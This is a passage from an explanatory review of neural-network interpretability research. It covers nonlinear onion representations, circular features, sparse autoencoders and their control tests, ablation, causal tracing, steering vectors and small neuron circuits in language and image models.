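*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a clearer case of networks storing information in a form other than directions. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single list of activations, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. Each symbol was one of 30, so a separate direction for each symbol in each position would take 270 directions, while the smallest networks had 48 or 64 neurons.

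These small networks instead use the same direction for a symbol wherever it appears, and represent its position by the size of its contribution. In a simplified version, the sequence A, B, C becomes

A + 0.1 × B + 0.01 × C.

The network reads the largest part, A, subtracts it, reads B, and so on. The team calls this an onion representation. To test it, they tried three methods of replacing one symbol in the stored sequence with another, and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The first method assumed that each position has its own set of directions, the second that each pair of neighbouring symbols does, and the third that size encodes position. The table shows how often each method worked.

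| Method | 64 neurons (%) | 128 neurons (%) | 1,024 neurons (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions for each position | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Directions for each pair | 1 | 54 | 100 |
| Size for each position | 87 | 89 | 94 |

In the 64-neuron networks, an ordinary non-linear probe that read the whole sequence at once also failed. Probes worked only if they removed each symbol before reading the next. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose either the wrong feature or the wrong kind of probe.

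The larger networks had enough dimensions for separate directions and used them. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the onion representation suits sequences that a network reads back in order, and that they haven't shown transformers using anything like it.

### Whether a circle counts against the theory

Whether circular features fit the linear representation hypothesis depends on which of two claims the hypothesis makes. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that the activations for several features add up, and a more intense feature has a longer vector in the same direction. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper that popularised the hypothesis, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition had mixed up the two claims.

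The circle of days refutes the first claim but is compatible with the second. Engels's team found that the circle's radius varied with the feature's intensity, which makes the full shape more like a cone. They agree that the circle is linear in that it lies in a small flat subspace. Olah considers the second claim much more important. If it were false, he writes, "it's back to the drawing board", whereas most existing methods would need little change to handle circles.

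Mathematically, the circle can be described as two linear features, its cosine and its sine, but neither means much by itself. With Monday at angle zero, the cosine is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and rotating the axes would give an equally good pair with different values. The circle can also be described as seven features, one for each day. Projecting onto the direction that points at Monday gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a linear probe for "Monday" works perfectly on a circle. Successful probes for single days therefore can't distinguish a circle from seven separate features.

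Olah suggests that a single continuous feature is the more natural description if a model represents midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels's team ran a similar test on Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The representations of the early phrases shifted towards the day before and those of the late phrases towards the day after, which favours a continuous circle.

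The hypothesis therefore now allows a feature to occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction, as long as features still add and scale. The onion networks are a counterexample even to this version, because lengthening a symbol's vector changes the symbol's position in the sequence instead of its intensity. They show that not all neural networks represent all features linearly, but they are small recurrent networks trained on one artificial task.

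### Stating a claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues try to prevent such confusion with a definition that a single experiment can test. Besides naming the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset, a claim has to specify how to measure error and how much of it to allow. It must then say whether it concerns formation or use. For formation, some *W* and *b* must exist such that

average error of *Wh* + *b* ≤ ε,

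where *h* is the activation and ε is the error allowed. For use, changing that representation must change the model's output in the way the feature predicts.

This works well for Othello. With ε set at 5%, the statement "OthelloGPT's fifth layer linearly represents mine, yours and empty in random legal games" is true, but it becomes false if "black" and "white" replace "mine" and "yours". Adding the "mine" direction to the activations then tests whether the model uses this representation. For GPT-2's circle of days, the evidence so far supports only the claim that the model forms the representation, not that it uses it.

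The definition is less helpful for curved representations. It allows a feature to be a list of numbers, so a circle of days meets the definition if researchers define the feature as the cosine and sine of the day's angle, even though Lee and colleagues list circles as counterexamples. If researchers instead define the feature as the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, a linear probe on a perfect circle can account for only about two-thirds of the variation. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies on a curve, but it meets the definition as a single number unless ε is very small.

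## Learned dictionaries of features and their control comparisons

A probe can only find properties that researchers have already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, without needing labels. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of these directions, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents.

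### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, takes a layer's activations *x* and calculates how active each entry is:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is a list of weights and *b*ᵢ is a constant. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction *d*ᵢ by its activity and adds up the results:

*x*′ = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

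|*x* − *x*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for activity, weighted by λ. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the activities small and the directions long.

Suppose *x* is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild *x* exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the solution with one active entry. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* most active entries.

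The method follows from the theory of superposition, which holds that neurons respond to unrelated things because the network has more features than neurons. If so, a dictionary with many more entries than neurons might give each feature its own entry.

A person or a language model labels an entry by reading passages that activate it and describing what they have in common. The label's score measures how well a language model can predict the entry's activity from the label alone, as in OpenAI's 2023 project on neurons.

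Researchers had already used sparse codes to make word vectors easier to interpret. Klindt and colleagues describe studies in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group whose other words all scored highly on the same dimension. In a 2015 study, people were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with sparse ones. In a 2012 study, the figures were 46% for a standard compression method and 92% for a sparse one.

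### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Before turning to autoencoders, Anthropic's researchers tried to build a language model without superposition. They trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023).

They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one kind, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two kinds of text, even though there is no superposition.

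The team then trained autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model, using eight billion sets of activations. The dictionary they studied most had 4,096 entries. One researcher rated how interpretable entries and neurons were, without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, so an entry couldn't score well on its strongest examples alone. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the dictionary entries and 0 for the neurons, but this comparison depends on one rater and only 162 entries and neurons. The team had also left out 460 entries that never or almost never fired.

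Entries had a smaller advantage over neurons in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude used each label to judge which words the entry or neuron would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One entry responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training text was in that script, but it made up 81% of the text on which the entry was active and 98% of the text on which it was strongly active. No single neuron behaved similarly. The entry missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", but a second Arabic entry responded to it. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting the next word.

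*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently introduced the same approach. It also rescored its labels on randomly chosen text to check that the high scores didn't come only from the text that activated each entry most.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at a time, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), which left about 12 million working entries.

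The most famous dictionary entry fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. Another Claude model rated about 1,000 passages on which the entry was active, and judged all those with the strongest activation highly consistent with the label. These ratings don't measure how often the entry fails to fire when the bridge comes up, and the team had chosen the entry as an easy case. Raising its activation also made Claude write about the bridge, as Lee and colleagues note.

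### Dictionaries from random networks

If a dictionary shows what a model has learned, a dictionary from an untrained model should look much worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

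- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, except that the trained word vectors at the model's input and output stayed in place

In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors. A language model labelled 100 randomly chosen entries from each dictionary, then used the labels to judge which words activated each entry.

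In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar for trained and random versions.

A network with random weights still preserves some of the structure in text. The word "file" enters the network as the same vector every time, so a dictionary entry can learn to fire on "file" even if the network has learned nothing. The label "the word *file*" is correct and predicts the entry's activity very well. A high score therefore doesn't show that an entry reflects something the model learned in training.

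Heap's team did find a difference between trained and random models when it measured how many different tokens activated each entry. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as would be expected if they represented more abstract things, whereas entries in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The team therefore doesn't claim that dictionaries from trained models are meaningless.

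Bricken's team had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of its one-layer model. The dictionary learned from the shuffled model contained many entries for single words, and the team could make little sense of the rest. The two studies are compatible, because Heap's team also found a clearer gap between trained and random versions in its smaller models than in its larger ones.

### Training the same dictionary twice

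A second control is to train the autoencoder twice on the same model and data, changing only its random starting values. If the dictionary entries are the model's own building blocks, both runs should find them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They paired entries across the two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity. An entry counted as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 for both the encoder's weights and the decoder's directions. This threshold is fairly loose because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but unrelated directions would be much closer to perpendicular.

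Only 42% of the entries were shared between runs, and only 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 entries from Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

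Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They compared only the decoder's directions and let several entries match the same one, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. They called an entry stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. The results depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. (JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each entry.)

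| Type | Average active entries | Variance explained (%) | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

The original type is by far the most consistent, but it reconstructs the activations least accurately. Longer training doesn't make TopK fully consistent, as its share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

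Removing stable entries from the reconstruction also harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. More unstable entries were removed because they fire less often. Labels mentioned substrings, such as fragments of words, for 39% of unstable entries and 11% of stable ones.

The unstable entries rarely reappear individually, but as a group they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov's team made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the first eighty almost perfectly from every seed, but entries for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Dictionaries from different runs can cover the same plane with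 different directions. The circle of weekdays could cause the same problem, because a circle has no natural set of axes.

This test also distinguished trained from random networks. In dictionaries from a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although many labels still scored well. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal a failure that isn't visible in label scores. But it can't show that a stable entry is one of the model's own units, because every run uses the same method and could produce the same error.

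### Splitting and absorption

The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken's smallest dictionary, with 512 entries, had one entry for base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The team could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

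A larger dictionary can split one feature from a smaller dictionary into several narrower ones. Bricken's team called this feature splitting, and thought the larger dictionaries showed the same features in finer detail. If so, the exact size of the dictionary may not matter much. But one of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred entries for the word "the" in contexts such as mathematics or physics. Instead of having a feature for each combination, a model might represent "the" and "physics" separately and add them. Bricken's team suspected that at least some of the narrow entries were real, because a dedicated feature for "the" in physics can predict the next word more precisely than the sum of two general features.

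Leask and colleagues tested whether a dictionary's entries are the smallest pieces of a model's representation. According to Paulo and Belrose, the team trained a second autoencoder on the entries, and it broke them down into more specific parts, which suggests that the entries are not the smallest pieces.

Chanin and colleagues described a related problem, absorption, in 2024. A dictionary might have a general entry for words that start with "L" and a specific one for "lion". Sometimes only the specific one fires on "lion", though both would be expected to.

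The activity penalty can cause this. Suppose the activations for "lion" are (1, 1), where the first number represents the initial "L" and the second everything else about the word. Reconstructing this with the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes a total activity of 2, while a single "lion" entry at (0.71, 0.71) takes 1.41. Training therefore favours a "lion" entry that includes the "L", and the general "L" entry stays inactive on this word.

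Absorption makes labels misleading in a way that is hard to notice. Every word that activates the general entry may start with "L", so the label looks right, but the entry fails to activate on some other words that start with "L". Anyone using the entry to monitor a model would miss those words too. Absorption may not affect all dictionaries equally. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in theirs, though they caution that the standard test for it may not suit MLP layers.

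### Classifying and steering

If dictionary entries correspond to a model's concepts, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then trained a probe on those entries. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B directly.

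An autoencoder calculates its entries from the activations, so it can't add information to them. It could still help by picking out the right directions, especially when there are few examples or some labels are wrong. The team therefore also varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples.

To keep the comparison fair, the team asked what a practitioner would gain from having dictionary probes as an extra option. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of data and measured its performance on another. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option made average performance slightly worse. The option gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. For data with wrong labels, they compared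 a single dictionary probe directly with an ordinary one and again found no advantage for the dictionary probe.

Dictionary probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test examples differed from the training examples. One dictionary probe learned to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and was then tested in other languages. It used eight dictionary entries, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects related to scientific experiments. Removing the less relevant entries helped a little on this task, but on another task, recognising politicians, the probe needed all eight.

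Wu, Arora and colleagues similarly found in *AxBench* (2025) that asking a model for what they wanted worked better than steering it by activating dictionary entries. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would put less work into sparse autoencoders, after ordinary probes did better than the autoencoders at recognising harmful requests.

These results show that dictionaries are a poor choice for detecting a concept when labelled examples of it are available. The results are weaker evidence about whether a dictionary's entries match the model's own features, because a dictionary could contain many real features and still perform worse than an ordinary probe if its reconstruction leaves something out.

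### Discovery without labels

Defenders of dictionaries reply that they are mainly useful for finding things nobody was looking for. A good example is the entry for base64 strings that contain ordinary text, which anyone is unlikely to have thought of training a probe for. Engels, who co-wrote the critical study of classification, had earlier used dictionaries to find the circles of weekdays and months. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite work in which dictionaries helped researchers remove bias from a classifier and find undesirable features in a model that rates answers, but they point out that each such study examined a single example and that comparisons with other methods varied in rigour.

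A fair test of dictionaries as a discovery tool would compare them with other methods that need no labels. MLP neurons are an obvious choice, especially since they appear to give equally sparse descriptions of what a model is doing. In the residual stream, individual dimensions are much harder to interpret, so there are fewer good alternatives to dictionaries.

Gerasimov's team showed that the instability is partly avoidable. They pooled the entries of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the entries that reappeared most often, and used them as the starting point for a brief round of training. The new dictionaries were more consistent and reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. The method requires training several dictionaries to get one, but it gives researchers more reason to trust the entries.

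### Whether the network is built from its features

This evidence bears on a 2024 argument by Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who separated the strong and weak versions of the linear representation hypothesis. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but denied that this shows a network is built from such directions, or that a complete list of them would explain it. Bricken's team had deliberately left open whether features are what a model is made of or just a convenient description.

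Smith also separated the assumption that the network works entirely with directions from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. Dictionary research often combines the two, but the first could be true without the second. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has a clear job but doesn't describe anything in the input or output. If a network had a direction for such a counter, looking at the text that activates it might reveal nothing about what it does.

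He illustrated the trouble with ever-larger dictionaries by imagining a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six entries would describe it correctly. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each coloured shape. Every entry would have a perfect label, but the dictionary would hide how the network combines colour and shape. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every example in the data.

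His deepest objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular, an idea he borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess program might prefer one move to another because it has searched 200 moves ahead and the first move led to better positions on average. The preference must appear somewhere in the program, but there may be no component that represents the reason for it. Likewise, bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce without representing that goal. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, a search through its dictionary for a "goal" entry could find nothing.

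A defender of the strong version could answer that the missing features are also directions, just ones people don't understand. Smith replied that one could refute this by finding a structure that has a clear function in the network but isn't a direction, such as the circles of weekdays. He also argued that if a model had one true set of features, a large enough dictionary should converge on it, and he knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models. Gerasimov's artificial data later provided a partial exception, since every run recovered the eighty features that pointed in unrelated directions.

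Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so the chess program only shows that tacit knowledge is possible. Nobody has measured how much of what language models know is tacit.

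## Switching neurons off and pushing along directions

Probes and dictionaries find patterns in a network's activations, but a pattern can be present without affecting the output. Suppose neurons A and B both fire on French text because they receive the same signal from an earlier layer, but only A affects later layers. Recordings would show two French neurons, and a probe could use either. An intervention would tell them apart, because setting A to zero would make the model worse at French, while setting B to zero would not change its output.

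The two main kinds of intervention are ablation, which switches off part of a network to see what gets worse, and steering, which adds a direction to the activations to see how the output changes.

### How ablation can mislead

Ablation can make an important neuron look useless if another part of the network compensates. If two neurons carry the same signal and the next layer uses whichever is larger, removing either one has no effect, but removing both destroys the signal. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a pair of neurons from image networks often did more damage than the two separate removals added together, a sign of such redundancy.

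Setting a neuron to zero can also make the network fail for reasons unrelated to what the neuron detects. If a neuron always outputs between 4 and 6, for example, a zero gives the next layer a number it never received in training. Researchers therefore often set a neuron to its average output instead, or to its output on some other input.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting neurons in an image network to their average activations did more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because ReLU neurons often output zero but may rarely output their average value. A neuron's measured importance therefore depends partly on what replaces its activation.

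### Selective neurons in image networks

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether neurons that respond mostly to one category matter more than others. They scored selectivity by the difference in average activations, a measure that Gale's team later found overstates selectivity. Then they removed neurons one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so selective neurons tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing others.

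The team mainly wanted to know why some networks do better than others on new inputs, so they compared networks that had learned real categories with networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. The memorising networks lost accuracy faster as the team removed more neurons. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new photographs also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. The team concluded that selective neurons might even be harmful, and that methods that study them could be misleading.

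Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides what a selective neuron does. They trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of place and found a neuron that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Because overall accuracy is an average over all 365 categories, a 0.2-point drop corresponds to a total of about 73 points, and these two categories account for about half of it. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

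With 365 categories, the largest drop may look big for almost any neuron. Zhou's team therefore ran the same test on random directions, by rotating the layer's axes, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. Removing a neuron hurt performance on particular categories more than removing a random direction did. Bau's team, which included Zhou, had earlier found that neurons also match human concepts better than random directions do.

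Each category still relied on more than one neuron. Removing the five neurons that mattered most for a category lowered accuracy on it by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Training also affected how specialised the neurons were. When the team randomly switched off half of a layer's neurons at each training step, a common technique called dropout, information about each category was spread much more evenly over that layer.

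Zhou and colleagues regard their results as compatible with those of Morcos's team, since a neuron can be vital for recognizing bedrooms but barely affect average accuracy. Neither study could show whether a network needs to learn selective neurons, because ablation tests only what a trained network depends on, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews later experiments and concludes that networks don't need to learn selective neurons and sometimes perform worse when they do. But timing may matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing such neurons does more damage early in training than later.

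### Where a model stores facts

Interventions can also help to locate a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how a version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
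3. Repeat the noisy run with some of the saved activations put back, and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Restoring the outputs of MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect. Meng's team concluded that these layers store such facts. They then changed the weights in one of these layers so that the model gave a different answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

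In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers with the strongest causal tracing effects, as they should if tracing shows where a fact is stored. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of an edit was close to zero. Edits often succeeded in layers where the tracing effect was weak, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

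Tracing shows which activations are enough to restore an answer after noise has disrupted it, while editing shows which weights can change the answer. Many layers can be edited to add "Rome" to the residual stream, regardless of where "Paris" came from. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact, although tracing may still show where the information passes through.

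Many neurons may contribute to the same fact. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examined methods that train models to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Changing a model's answers doesn't show where a fact was stored or that it is gone.

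### Pushing along a direction

Steering changes a layer's activations *h* by adding a direction *v*, usually in the residual stream:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. A popular method of finding *v* is contrastive activation addition, which uses examples with and without some behaviour, such as flattery:

*v* = average *h* with the behaviour − average *h* without it.

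If the activations are (3, 1) and (5, 3) with flattery, and (1, 1) and (1, 3) without it, the averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so their difference, *v*, is (3, 0).

If adding *v* makes the model flatter people more and subtracting it makes it flatter them less, later layers must respond to that direction, which a successful probe can't establish. But steering doesn't show that the model normally produces flattery this way, or that the direction is the only one that works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors made from seven types of training prompt and found that, for the same behaviour, different types gave clearly different directions that worked about equally well.

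Steering also works much better for some behaviours than for others. Studies that Braun cites found that a vector can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs, and that strong steering can make the text worse. To find out why, he analysed Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired examples pointed in similar directions. If the differences for three pairs are (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1), their average, (3, 0), represents all three well. If the differences are instead (3, 0), (−1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which matches the second and third poorly and points partly away from the second. Steering also worked better when the examples with and without the behaviour were further apart along *v*, relative to the spread within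 each group.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, and it resembles the finding that, for many relations, the step from one word to the other differs from pair to pair. But a badly defined behaviour could also produce both scattered differences and unreliable steering, so the correlations don't prove that the model's representation is curved.

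*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the theory more directly. Hewitt trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, when he added it at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each produced their own behaviour, but whose sum produced an unrelated third one.

These results conflict even with the version of the hypothesis that requires only that features add and scale. Under that version, a longer vector should make a feature more intense, not replace it with another. Non-linear layers make such replacement possible. Suppose one later neuron switches on when the score along *v* passes 2, and a second switches on when the score passes 6 and cancels the first. A push of 3 produces the first neuron's effect, and a push of 7 produces the second's.

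One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, and the model may never produce similar ones by itself. He replies that averages of activations and directions from sparse autoencoders are no more natural, and he asks critics to define "natural" precisely. This is a good argument against assuming that a steering vector stands for a feature, but it is less convincing about how the model represents ordinary text. Hewitt accepts that some directions may truly be linear.

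Strong steering can make a model behave strangely. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons in turn was pushed up and down. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, including "I am a smallpox virus," the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

At the highest setting, the added vector was 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector at that layer, and the researchers tried smaller pushes only if the reply was incoherent. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the same prompts were processed in different batches. The smallpox reply therefore shows what the model does when one direction overwhelms the others, but it is weak evidence of what the neuron does in ordinary text.

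### Small circuits of neurons

Whenever an MLP neuron fires, it pushes the residual stream along a fixed line, which is similar to steering. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as vectors from trained methods. Several other studies in 2026 used interventions to revive the idea that neurons are worth studying individually, which many researchers had abandoned in favour of dictionaries.

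Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the neurons with the highest estimates, and set all the others to their averages. The neurons they kept form a circuit, in which the same neuron at two different words counts as two units. They measured how well a circuit works alone by its faithfulness:

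faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) ÷ (whole model − nothing).

Each term is the model's preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every unit is set to its average. If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 1 for nothing and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.9.

A circuit can be faithful even if the model has a backup elsewhere, so the team also removed only the circuit and applied the same formula. This second score, called completeness, should be close to zero if no backup exists.

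About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Neurons are also part of the model, so using them avoids the error that sparse autoencoders introduce when reconstructing its activations.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than dictionaries, partly because they used the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of the neurons themselves. Each output is a sum over many neurons, and no function acts on each number separately, so there is little reason to expect the individual axes to mean anything. Circuits made from these outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made from neurons. A more accurate estimate of each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with dictionaries.

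The team also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions from a circuit of 257 and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activations of the other groups also changed the model's top answer as expected, except for the group labelled "state".

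The team varied the activation of just one neuron from the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of this kind. On most of them, this was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

This is good evidence that single neurons can have specific, understandable effects. But the 23 neurons aren't a fair sample, because the team chose them for having descriptions that made sense. The neurons in a small circuit might also take part in many other circuits, so finding the circuit doesn't show that each neuron has only one function. And if the model uses about 100 neurons for a simple grammar rule, it doesn't have one neuron per concept.

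### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues tested how much a model depends on weak activations in general, rather than in one task. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many small networks, or experts, in each layer. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total per layer. When they kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

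A different set of neurons survives for each token, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the model's neurons are useless. It shows that weak activations, though numerous, matter little on average, which supports the common practice of describing a neuron by its strongest activations. However, loss is averaged over all kinds of text, and the AlexNet experiments showed that an average can hide severe damage to a few categories.

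The 92.2% figure also excludes each layer's shared expert, which processes every token and which the team left intact. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai, who repeated the test, calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert is counted. If the neurons to keep are selected from the full set, including those in the shared expert, keeping 12% is enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

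The replication covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons the model needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. These are the results for four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
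| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone trying to explain a single prediction in a larger model would therefore have many more neurons to deal with.

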